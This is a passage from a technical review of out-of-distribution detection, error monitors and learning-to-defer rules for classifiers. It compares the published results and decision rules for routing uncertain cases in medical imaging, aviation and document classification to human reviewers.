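Guérin and colleagues also ranked six real monitors by how well they spotted foreign images and by how well they spotted errors, and the rankings differed. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the training features and rejects anything outside them. It clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for foreign images. The benefit of capping unusually high feature values, which helped the nearest-neighbour score on ImageNet, was clearest when errors were the target. A developer who picks a detector from an OOD leaderboard may therefore pick the wrong one for catching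 mistakes.

The change of target also affects how to fit a monitor. Guérin and colleagues tried fitting Outside-the-Box without misclassified training images. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes. Leaving misclassified images out raised the monitor's average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision (the share of rejected predictions that were wrong) stayed at 0.68. The gain is small but requires no new data.

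### Features that miss what is foreign

Li and colleagues' criticism would apply even if an operator wanted only to find foreign inputs. They trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it reached 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because the network could separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning to separate cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

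For larger networks, Li and colleagues estimated how much of the failure comes from the features and how much from the score. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a simple linear classifier, which they called an "oracle", on features from both familiar and foreign images. A real detector never has such examples. They treated the oracle's AUROC on held-out images as the best that any feature-based method could achieve, and called the remaining error irreducible. Even the oracle could not clearly separate difficult foreign images from familiar ones.

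A detector could in principle beat the oracle, because the oracle is limited to a flat boundary through the feature space, while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores produce curved ones. In tests on twelve models of varying size, however, the best of six common methods consistently did worse than the oracle.

Much of that gap comes from features that are irrelevant to the particular foreign inputs. Li and colleagues pooled familiar and foreign features, found the directions in which they varied most, and kept however many of those directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle.

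An operator can't choose directions this way without knowing what kinds of unfamiliar inputs will arrive. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that most helped the score detect images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes, made it much worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. Refined versions of the Mahalanobis score, which try to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only familiar data, brought little or no improvement on the transformers.

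Softmax confidence has a different weakness: it measures doubt about which known class applies. A network can be unsure about an ordinary ImageNet photograph that shows several objects, even though the photograph is familiar. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, confidence-based scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. With these scores, a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images also passed over 60% of foreign ones, on average across 14 models. Adding softmax confidence to the Mahalanobis score helped for some combinations of network and data but not others.

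They found the same pattern in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of the examples from another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three answers, so the model may have judged many of those examples correctly. Guérin and colleagues don't count accepting a correctly judged example as a mistake.

### Attempted repairs

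Outlier exposure, one of several attempts to get around these limits, trains the classifier to give uncertain predictions on a set of known foreign inputs. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection on most tests with new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. If a hospital changed its camera, a classifier trained this way could misclassify more ordinary images even while detecting more foreign ones.

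Another approach is to add a class for "everything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This fits the dermatology results of Guha Roy and colleagues, who found that detection of unseen conditions improved as they added rare conditions to the training data. Unseen skin diseases probably resemble known ones more often than unseen animals and objects resemble cups or skyscrapers.

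Ensembles of networks, and Bayesian methods with the same purpose, treat disagreement between plausible models as a sign of unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement comes from limited training data. With unlimited data it would vanish, but foreign inputs would still exist. In their small experiment with a Bayesian final layer, detection got worse as they added training data. Disagreement therefore measures something other than foreignness, but it can still help in practice. Guha Roy and colleagues' ensemble, for example, detected rare skin conditions better than a single network did.

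Density models may seem to answer the right question because they estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. But the odds that an input is foreign depend on a ratio:

$$
\frac{P(\text{foreign}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)}\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\mid \text{foreign})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})}
$$

A density model of familiar inputs supplies only the denominator of the ratio of foreign to familiar density. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for familiar inputs or 2 for foreign ones. The ratio is then $e^{2x-2}$, so the best detector treats larger values as more foreign, which gives an AUROC of 0.921. Using the exact density of the familiar values gives only 0.855, because it also flags values such as −2, almost all of which are familiar. A badly wrong model that places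 the familiar mean far below zero ranks the inputs in the best order.

Something similar happens with real features. Li and colleagues fitted normal distributions to the ImageNet features of each class, then worsened the fit on purpose by moving the covariance towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. Detection of unfamiliar images improved steadily as the fit got worse. Generative models of whole images did not solve the problem either. Among models trained on celebrity faces, those with a better fit were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images, and a modern diffusion model failed badly. Some generative models even assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

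Li and colleagues recommend that developers first decide whether they want to detect a shift at all. For noisy images or images from another hospital, users may prefer a classifier that copes with the change. Engineers design networks to keep their outputs stable under such changes, so those outputs are a poor way to detect them. When developers do want detection, Li and colleagues call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Their own ratio shows the difficulty, since its numerator requires some assumption about what such inputs look like.

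### Far-off inputs and richer features

The critics' results matter less in the many applications that need only a check for inputs of the wrong kind. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) tests such a check on a model that outlines lung tumours. The detector gave kidney and pancreas scans average probabilities of 0.82 to 0.93 of being foreign. It misclassified none of the 60 such scans in which the model had outlined only a small volume. On foreign scans closer to the training data, results depended more on how the developers had pretrained the network.

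A classifier's own features are not always good enough even for this easier task. In *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), a network fine-tuned on images from a single domain let through 38.9% of images from other domains, at a threshold that passed 95% of familiar ones. A nearest-neighbour detector using a pretrained network without fine-tuning let through only 0.9%, but it also let through 79.7% of unfamiliar images from within the domain. An operator could therefore use a separate pretrained network to screen out images from other domains, but would need another way to catch an unknown disease in an ordinary-looking photograph.

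Larger pretrained networks do narrow the gap on these near cases. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) applied a Mahalanobis score without class labels to three sizes of DINOv3, a network pretrained on a very large image collection. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, AUROC rose from 0.864 for the smallest network to 0.923 for the next and 0.970 for the largest. With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and two harder sets of foreign images, it rose from 0.714 to 0.865 on one set and from 0.700 to 0.908 on the other. The choice of score also mattered less as the network grew. On the harder sets, the average difference between Mahalanobis and a much more complex detector shrank from 0.093 to 0.005.

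This weakens Li and colleagues' argument from the dog example, which depends on a network that has learned only to separate a few familiar classes. They accept that pretraining helps, but the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an irreducible error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. This error is how often even the oracle would rank a random foreign image as more familiar than a random familiar one.

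*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and even harder benchmark. It contains 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its thousand classes, such as a small fish called a Denison barb that the original annotators had labelled "electric ray". Because these images came through the same collection process as the familiar ones, a detector can't exploit a difference in source. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The best combination, a refined Mahalanobis score on a 7-billion-parameter version of DINOv3, still let through 64.4% of the foreign images at a threshold that passed 95% of familiar ones. The benchmark is extreme by design, since people had already mistaken every one of these images for a known class. But a deferral system has most to gain from catching such cases, because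 the wrong label looks plausible.

### A detector that failed because of its test

Some reported failures are due more to the test than to the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds to Li and colleagues with an example from document classification. A Mahalanobis-type detector that measures how a network responds to small disturbances scored an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the network's training data and the detector's reference set both included memos, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from both and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 0.911.

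The correction did not remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. When Balachandran held out four document classes in turn, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, while an oracle given the same signals reached 0.96 to 0.99. In a counterpart to the dog example, where the foreign class was a newsgroup about Mac hardware, every detector without foreign examples scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the oracle scored 0.882. Balachandran considers the two criticisms complementary because a developer can fix a faulty benchmark, but the gap between detector and oracle persists on clean ones.

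### Errors that nobody has labelled

Another objection to Guérin and colleagues' proposal is that nobody can label a classifier's errors on a shift that has not happened yet. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, call the definition of model scope "purely theoretical" because it requires the correct answer for every possible input. Guérin and two of his original co-authors co-wrote that paper.

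The objection does not entirely defeat the proposal. The monitors that Guérin and colleagues tested learn from the training set, as familiarity detectors do, and need foreign inputs with labelled errors only for evaluation. But a test on brightened and blurred photographs measures how well a monitor catches errors caused by brightness and blur, so a clinic worried about a new disease or an unknown camera must assume that the result carries over. Supporters of familiarity scores also assume that the classifier does worse on unfamiliar inputs, and field data can test this only for shifts that have already occurred.

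### Model scope in aviation

Dario and colleagues treat familiarity and model scope as complements. They studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and applied three monitors in sequence. The first checks that the aircraft's position and angle fall within the conditions the system was designed for. The second, an OOD monitor, compares four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with their range in the training images. After the network has run, a scope monitor compares the network's internal values with those recorded during correct detections.

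In their terminology, an OOD monitor uses only the input, not the network's response. They therefore class the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores as scope monitors, although most researchers call them OOD detectors. This makes it risky to apply one study's findings about "OOD monitors" to another.

The runway network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The following percentages come from the rates that Dario and colleagues report:

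| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of all errors caught | Share of rejected images with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design conditions | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Scope | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

About 20% of images rejected at random would contain errors. The OOD monitor barely improved on that rate, while the scope monitor caught about as many errors as the OOD monitor with roughly half the rejections. This supports Guérin and colleagues' claim that errors on familiar-looking images need a separate monitor.

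The result reversed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With mild random noise, the network was wrong on 31.9% of images, and the scope monitor caught only 12% of those errors. With heavy noise, it caught only 6%. The OOD monitor caught all the errors, but it did so by rejecting nearly every image, including the 68% that the network got right under mild noise. Its task was also easy because the corruptions can directly change the properties it measures. Dario and colleagues suggest that noise disturbs the internal values the scope monitor uses, so it makes sense to filter out obviously abnormal images first. They accept the many false alarms on corrupted images because such corruption is rare, but conclude that all three monitors reject too many good predictions for use in safety-critical systems.

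*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) defines model scope differently. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to monitor a system's internal picture of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs. The paper therefore defines an input as within scope if the network's internal representation contains the features that its predictions rely on, such as runway edges and threshold markings. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer for each input, but an input within scope is no longer guaranteed a correct prediction.

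Valentin and colleagues broke the network's internal representation down into 512 recurring patterns and trained a simple classifier to judge from the active patterns whether an image was within scope. The classifier used only 34 of the patterns and reached an AUROC of 0.96. The out-of-scope images were crops that left out all four corners of the runway, so the network could not locate them. The in-scope images were ordinary crops, whether or not the network located the corners accurately. The network's median error on ordinary test crops was 1.9 pixels, but its mean error was 4.4 because a minority of predictions were far off. Valentin and colleagues estimate that an error of more than two pixels can misplace the aircraft by hundreds of metres. They did not test whether the classifier catches these large errors, which Guérin and colleagues' definition would count as out of scope.

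## The case for comparing the classifier's errors with the reviewer's

Catching a classifier's mistake helps only if the reviewer then gets the case right. Researchers who study learning to defer therefore compare the classifier's expected error with the reviewer's on each case. In their framework, an input's unfamiliarity matters only if it changes how often the classifier or the reviewer is wrong.

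### The optimal rule

Let $h(x)$ be the classifier's prediction, $m$ the reviewer's decision and $\ell$ the loss, a number that says how bad a decision is when the correct label is $y$. Each review also costs $c$, in the same units. The expected cost of a case is then

$$
\text{cost}(x)=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,h(x))\mid x] & \text{if the classifier decides}\\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(y,m)\mid x]+c & \text{if the reviewer decides}\end{cases}
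$$

The total cost is a sum over cases, so the operator minimises it by taking the cheaper option each time. That means deferring exactly when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the reviewer's expected loss plus the cost of review. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the rule in this general form. If every error counts as one, and $e_h(x)$ and $e_m(x)$ are the chances that the classifier and the reviewer get case $x$ wrong, it becomes

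$$
\text{defer}\iff e_h(x)-e_m(x)>c
$$

When some errors are worse than others, the comparison should use expected loss rather than the probability of error. Suppose a missed melanoma counts as a loss of 10 and an unnecessary referral as a loss of 1. The classifier calls one mole benign with a 5% chance that it is melanoma, an expected loss of 0.5. It calls another mole melanoma with a 30% chance that it is benign, an expected loss of 0.3. If the reviewer is equally good at both, reviewing the first mole reduces expected loss more, even though the classifier is much less likely to be wrong about it.

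Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) also showed, in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, that the loss from a wrong choice is the distance between $e_h(x)-e_m(x)$ and $c$. A rough estimate of the difference therefore does little harm when the difference is close to $c$. Their derivation starts from a limit on the share of cases that may go to review, and under mild assumptions any such limit corresponds to some value of $c$.

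### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 cases, of which 500 are unfamiliar. The classifier misclassifies 20% of the unfamiliar cases and 4% of the rest.

| Who decides the 500 unfamiliar cases | Errors on those 500 | Errors on the other 9,500 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 100 | 380 | 480 |
| Reviewer who errs on 10% of them | 50 | 380 | 430 |
| Reviewer who errs on 30% of them | 150 | 380 | 530 |

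The detector is perfect in every row, and the classifier is five times as likely to err on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones. Deferral still increases errors if the reviewer errs more often than the classifier on the unfamiliar cases. Even with the better reviewer, 500 reviews prevent 50 errors, so deferral is worthwhile only if preventing one error is worth more than ten reviews.

Comparing averages may also miss a better choice of which cases to defer. Suppose the classifier errs on 5% of 400 of the unfamiliar cases and on 80% of the other 100, which again makes 100 errors. If the better reviewer errs on 10% throughout, deferring only the 100 hard cases leaves 410 errors in total, 20 fewer than deferring all 500, and takes a fifth as many reviews.

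The best cases to defer may even be familiar ones. Suppose 500 of the 9,500 familiar cases are ambiguous, and the classifier errs on 40% of these while the reviewer errs on 15%. Sending these 500 to review instead of the unfamiliar cases would leave 355 errors in total. Deferring by familiarity score would leave all 500 with the classifier.

### Chow's rule

If the reviewer is equally reliable on every case, $e_m$ is a constant and the operator needs to estimate only the classifier's error. This is the reject rule that C. K. Chow developed, in which every rejected case costs the same:

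$$
\text{defer}\iff e_h(x)>e_m+c
$$

When the classifier's probabilities are accurate, $e_h(x)$ is one minus its highest softmax probability, so the rule is a threshold on confidence. With a perfect reviewer and $c=0.1$, the classifier keeps a case if its confidence is at least 0.9. If the reviewer errs on 10% of cases, the threshold drops to 0.8. Soen and colleagues use the name "Chow's rule" for the general comparison too, whereas Jitkrittum and colleagues use it only when the reviewer is perfect.

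Other scores can also give optimal decisions if they rank cases in the same order as the gap $e_h(x)-e_m(x)$. A familiarity threshold is therefore optimal if the reviewer's advantage over the classifier grows steadily as cases become less familiar. A decline in the classifier's accuracy isn't enough, since the reviewer may get worse at the same rate.

### Learning the comparison from past decisions

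Nobody knows the two error rates for an individual case. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates the comparison from records that contain an input, its correct label and the reviewer's decision. One method, which Jitkrittum and colleagues apply to a fixed classifier and a second model in the reviewer's role, gives each record a target:

$$
z=\mathbf{1}[m=y]-\mathbf{1}[h(x)=y]
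$$

The target $z$ is 1 if only the reviewer was right, −1 if only the classifier was right, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. Its average over similar cases is the reviewer's accuracy minus the classifier's. If only the reviewer was right in 4 of 20 similar cases and only the classifier in 1, the average is 0.15, and deferral is worthwhile when a review costs less than 15% of what an error costs. A small model trained to predict $z$ can estimate this average for new inputs.

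Mozannar and Sontag, in 2020, instead trained the classifier and the deferral rule together. A classifier of limited capacity can then concentrate on cases that reviewers find hard and leave the others to them. They built the decision into ordinary classification training, and later work generalised their approach to several experts. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, write the loss for a set of fixed decision-makers as

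$$
-\sum_j (C_0-c_j)\log p_j
$$

Here $c_j$ is the cost of letting decision-maker $j$ handle the training case, including any fee, $C_0$ is an upper limit on that cost, and $p_j$ is the softmax share that the rule gives to $j$. Choices with lower costs have larger weights, so at the minimum each share is proportional to $C_0$ minus the expected cost. Suppose the classifier errs on 20% of cases like $x$, the reviewer errs on 10% and charges 0.05, and $C_0=1.05$. The expected costs are 0.20 for the classifier and 0.15 for the reviewer, so their weights are 0.85 and 0.90 and their shares are 48.6% and 51.4%. The case goes to the reviewer, who has the larger share.

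Researchers call such a loss consistent if decisions approach the optimum as the training loss approaches its minimum. For this loss, Montreuil and colleagues bound the excess decision cost by $2\sqrt{C_0u}$, where $u$ is how far the training loss is above its minimum. With $C_0=1.05$ and $u=0.01$, the bound is about 0.2, or about 20 extra errors per 100 cases. The guarantee means that minimizing the loss leads to the right rule, but it provides very little information about how close a particular system is to that rule.

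Losses without this property can lead a system to choose the wrong reviewer. Montreuil and colleagues study systems that choose both a reviewer and what extra information to buy for that reviewer. A fraud detection system, for instance, might request more details of a transaction. In one of their examples, the first reviewer has a cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first reviewer without extra information. But a plausible loss that multiplies a term for choosing the reviewer by a term for choosing the information effectively scores the two reviewers at 0.60 and 0.40 and picks the second, because the 0.90 option counts against the first reviewer even though nobody would use it.

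Past records may also lack the outcomes needed for the comparison. A lender that offered a customer one interest rate never learns how profitable another would have been. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this by weighting records. If staff offered a high rate to 20% of similar applicants, each of those records counts five times in the estimate of what would happen if everyone received that rate. This works only if staff based their choices on recorded information and had some chance of choosing each option for every applicant. A loan officer who let an applicant's manner in an interview influence the rate would break the first condition.

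Gao and colleagues tested their method on passages from biomedical journals that five people had labelled. When review was free, joint training earned a reward of 250.3, the same as the human labellers alone. At a review cost of 0.1 per case, it earned 239.7, compared with 220.3 for the humans alone and 231.2 for the algorithm alone. At a cost of 0.5, it relied entirely on the algorithm. A familiarity threshold does not automatically adjust to the cost of review in this way.

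### When confidence is enough

A cascade runs a small model first and calls a larger one, which uses more compute, when needed. Engineers often decide when to call the larger model using only the small model's confidence. This ignores how well the larger model would do on the case, yet it often works as well as more complex methods. Jitkrittum and colleagues explain that confidence gives the best possible trade-off if it ranks cases in the same order as the gap between the two models' errors. This condition holds when the larger model is equally likely to err on every case.

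Deferring the inputs on which the first model is least confident can be the wrong choice when the second model is a specialist. Suppose the first model has a 55% chance of being right about one image and a 70% chance for another, while the second model's chances are 30% and 95%. A rule based on confidence would defer the first image and lower its chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points, whereas the optimal rule would defer the second image and raise its chance by 25 points.

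Jitkrittum and colleagues tested deferral to a specialist model using ImageNet photographs. They trained the first model on all thousand classes. They trained a larger second model on every image in 119 dog classes and varied the share of the other images it received. When it received all of them, taking its confidence into account did little to improve accuracy. When it received only 4% or 2%, deferring based on the first model's confidence alone sent it many objects it could not recognise, and comparing the two models' confidence gave significantly better accuracy.

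That comparison runs the second model on every image, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the gap from the first model's output alone. This network also did better than confidence when the second model was a clear specialist. The second model's strengths were harder to predict when training included 8% of the non-dog images, and a version of the network that did well on its own training data failed to generalise.

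Deferring based on confidence also wastes reviews on cases that nobody can decide. In a test with CIFAR-100, the researchers gave the training images of up to 25 classes random labels. The smaller and larger models then did equally badly on those classes, but the confidence rule kept sending them to the larger model. A learned rule could avoid deferring them. A clinic faces the same problem when a photograph is too blurred for a dermatologist to read.

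Soen and colleagues repeated such tests in 2026, adding collections of skin lesion and tissue images. The methods performed similarly on clean data. Confidence did extremely badly with a specialist for skin lesions. Predicting the target $z$ worked well there but failed with a specialist for tissue images, possibly because of overfitting. Their own method was the best or second best across the corrupted settings. However, they trained all the learned rules on clean data of the same kind as the test data, so the experiments test how well a rule handles flawed models and provide little evidence about how it handles a later shift in the data.

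Their method also shows how this approach differs from anomaly detection. It compares two reweighted versions of the data, one favouring inputs that the classifier handles well and the other favouring inputs that the expert handles well. The deferral score is the ratio of the weights:

$$
\rho(x)\propto\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{-\ell(y,h(x))/\gamma}\mid x]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{-\ell(y,m)/\gamma}\mid x]}
$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ is a temperature that controls how strongly the weights respond to losses. A low ratio leads to deferral. The density of inputs at $x$ appears in both versions, so it cancels. The method therefore treats a rare input the same as a common one if their expected losses are equal, whereas an anomaly detector would flag the rare input for its rarity alone.

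### Distance to right and wrong answers

Heng and Soh keep the distances but change what they measure. They treat selective classification as a test between two hypotheses, that the classifier is right about $x$ or that it is wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the best test for any given rate of false alarms uses the ratio of the two densities:

$$
s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{correct}}(x)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(x)}
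$$

This ratio, $s(x)$, ranks cases in the same order as Chow's rule. If the classifier's overall error rate is $e$, the odds that it is right about $x$ are $s(x)(1-e)/e$. With an overall error rate of 20%, a ratio of 4 means a 6% chance of error on that input, and a ratio of 0.25 means a 50% chance. Plain familiarity scores do not separate the two groups.

Heng and Soh correct the nearest-neighbour score by measuring the distance $u_k$ to the $k$-th nearest correctly classified training case and the distance $v_k$ to the $k$-th nearest misclassified one:

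$$
s_{\Delta}(x)=\log v_k(x)-\log u_k(x)
$$

Suppose these distances are $u_k=0.40$ and $v_k=0.80$ for one input, and $0.20$ and $0.10$ for another. The second input is closer to the training data by both distances, so it would get the better plain distance score. The corrected scores are 0.69 and −0.69, which rank the first input higher because the second is nearer to the classifier's past mistakes than to its past correct predictions. In practice, Heng and Soh average the log-distances over the nearest $k$ cases. They correct the Mahalanobis score similarly, by estimating the class means and covariance separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

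They tested the scores on a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, using ImageNet and six variants that include sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted photographs. Most of the test sets mixed ordinary and shifted images. The table shows the average area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), multiplied by 100, where lower is better.

| Score | Average AURC × 100 |
|---|---|
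| Mahalanobis | 11.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 9.83 |
| Softmax confidence | 8.43 |
| Corrected Mahalanobis | 6.50 |
| Corrected nearest neighbour | 5.89 |
| Margin between the two highest raw class values | 5.67 |
| Corrected nearest neighbour plus margin | 5.01 |

The correction reduced the area by about 40% for both distances, which is too large a difference to dismiss as a quirk of the metric. But the margin, which uses no distances or record of past mistakes, did slightly better than either corrected distance. On Amazon reviews with a shifted test set, softmax confidence scored 13.9, better than the corrected distances (14.4 and 14.2) and much better than the uncorrected ones (22.2 and 21.3). The best combination scored 13.6. Past mistakes do improve a distance score, but the classifier's outputs may provide most of the benefit over confidence.

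The correction also needs enough mistakes to learn from. This CLIP model misclassifies about a fifth of ImageNet images, but a network that fits its training images almost perfectly, like one of those used by Guérin and colleagues, would provide very few mistakes.

The corrected nearest-neighbour score also approaches zero for any input far from both groups, however strange, because its two distances are nearly equal. Heng and Soh nevertheless report that their methods also did best in tests with new classes. They do not model a reviewer, so their scores rank cases by the classifier's risk without comparing it with the reviewer's.

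### CoDoC and other medical systems

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues present CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic model and considers both the model's errors and the clinicians'. It uses the model's confidence score to learn when to accept the model's prediction and when to rely on clinicians.

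In British breast cancer screening, two readers examine each case and disagreements go to arbitration. Compared with that procedure, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66%, without missing more cancers. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical, so these figures are estimates of what deferral could achieve, not results from a hospital that used it. A rule based on the confidence score also treats familiar and unfamiliar scans the same way when their scores are the same.

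*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists and a model had complementary strengths in diagnosing liver disease. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the model was better at early fibrosis, the scarring that precedes it. A decision model that divided the cases between them reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%. The combined system scored 0.92 out of 1 for accuracy in ranking disease stages on internal test data, and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external sets. Because the system also adapts to new data at test time, the external results do not show how a fixed rule would have performed.

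Uncertainty estimates can reduce the number of cases that a learned rule defers to humans. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* reports a test in which a model used medical records to identify whether patients had any additional diseases. Without deferral, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.70. Ordinary learning to defer reached 0.82 by passing 54% of patients to humans, while a version that also used the model's uncertainty reached the same score by passing 49%. Deferring by uncertainty alone brought only a minor benefit.

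### When the cases or the reviewers change

The main objection to this approach is that a rule learned from past cases is also a trained model, so it can fail for the same reason as the classifier. If a new camera produces images unlike any in the records, there is no data on whether the classifier or the reviewer does better on them, and the rule may fail to send the reviewer the cases that the classifier gets wrong.

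Gao and colleagues demonstrated this by training a classifier and a deferral rule on handwritten digits, then testing them on photographs of house numbers. With a review cost of 0.05, humans alone would have earned a reward of 43,066 and the classifier alone 6,083. The learned rule earned 19,912. It partly compensated for the classifier's weakness but deferred far too few cases.

Reviewers change as well. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) points out that learning to defer assumes fixed experts. Mou and Wynn derive the optimal rule without that assumption. If $\alpha_t(x)$ is the chance that the reviewer is right about $x$ at time $t$, and a review costs nothing extra, the system should defer when

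$$
\alpha_t(x)\ge\max_y P(y\mid x)
$$

The right-hand side is the best classifier's chance of being correct. Suppose that chance is 80% for an image, and a doctor is right about such cases 90% of the time in the morning but 75% at the end of her shift. The image should go to her in the morning but stay with the classifier at the end of her shift. Mou and Wynn allow the reviewer to change but assume that the link between inputs and labels stays the same, which excludes concept shift. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies rules that keep learning after deployment, including when experts' availability and skill drift and when images are corrupted. Such a rule can adapt only after it receives feedback on the changed cases.

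### A gate in front of the learned rule

Gao and colleagues respond by putting an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector in front of the learned rule. The detector sends cases that look unfamiliar straight to a human. The rule compares the classifier with the human only on the remaining cases, where its training data are relevant. The design assumes that people handle unusual cases better than the system does.

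The table below gives the total rewards in three of the tests. The two tests with digits used simulated humans and a review cost of 0.05. The text test used real labels from five people, and its training and test sets differed by design.

| Training data → test data | Humans alone | Algorithm alone | Learned rule | Learned rule behind a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers → handwritten digits | 34,835 | 30,098 | 35,109 | 35,120 |
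| Handwritten digits → house numbers | 43,066 | 6,083 | 19,912 | 43,066 |
| Biomedical text → shifted biomedical text | 425.0 | 346.8 | 326.7 | 425.0 |

In the text test, the learned rule did worse than the algorithm it was meant to improve. The gate fixed both failures by sending every case to humans, which prevents harm but doesn't divide the work between humans and the classifier. In the shift from house numbers to handwritten digits, where the learned rule still worked, the gate made almost no difference.

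A simulated task shows more clearly what a gate can add. Humans alone earned a reward of 1,821 at every shift size. Under the smallest shift, the learned rule earned 5,322 without a gate and 5,253 with one, a difference within the margin of error. Under the largest shift, the gate raised the reward from 2,654 to 2,978, well above what humans earned alone.

Gao and colleagues tuned the gate on a small set of cases from after the shift (150 in the text test) and chose the setting that gave the highest reward. To do the same, a hospital with a new scanner would first have to collect outcomes for cases scanned on it. Until then, the hospital would have to set the threshold using familiar cases alone.

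### One rule for likely errors and foreign inputs

A gate looks at familiarity first and expected errors second, so a case that is slightly strange and slightly uncertain can pass both checks. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule that adds the two concerns together. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of rejecting a familiar case and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of accepting a foreign one. The optimal system rejects an input when

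$$
(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\bigl(1-\max_y P_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)\bigr)+c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}>c_{\text{in}}
$$

The first term grows with the classifier's uncertainty about the known classes, and the second with the evidence that the input is out-of-distribution (OOD). Setting $c_{\text{out}}=0$ gives Chow's rule, while setting $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}=1$ removes the first term and leaves only OOD detection.

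The density ratio needed for rejection depends on the classifier's confidence. With $c_{\text{in}}=0.2$ and $c_{\text{out}}=0.1$, the system rejects a prediction made with 95% confidence only if the ratio exceeds 1.65. At 75% confidence, a ratio above 0.25 is enough. Below about 71%, the system rejects the case however familiar the input looks.

Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that confidence alone can give arbitrarily bad decisions when a class is missing from training. Suppose a lesion has a 45% chance of being disease A, a 5% chance of being disease B and a 50% chance of being an unknown disease. A classifier trained only on A and B rescales their chances to total 100%, so its confidence in A is 90%. Its confidence is only 50% for a second lesion that is equally likely to be A or B and cannot be the unknown disease. A confidence threshold would defer the second lesion first, although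 only the first might be the unknown disease.

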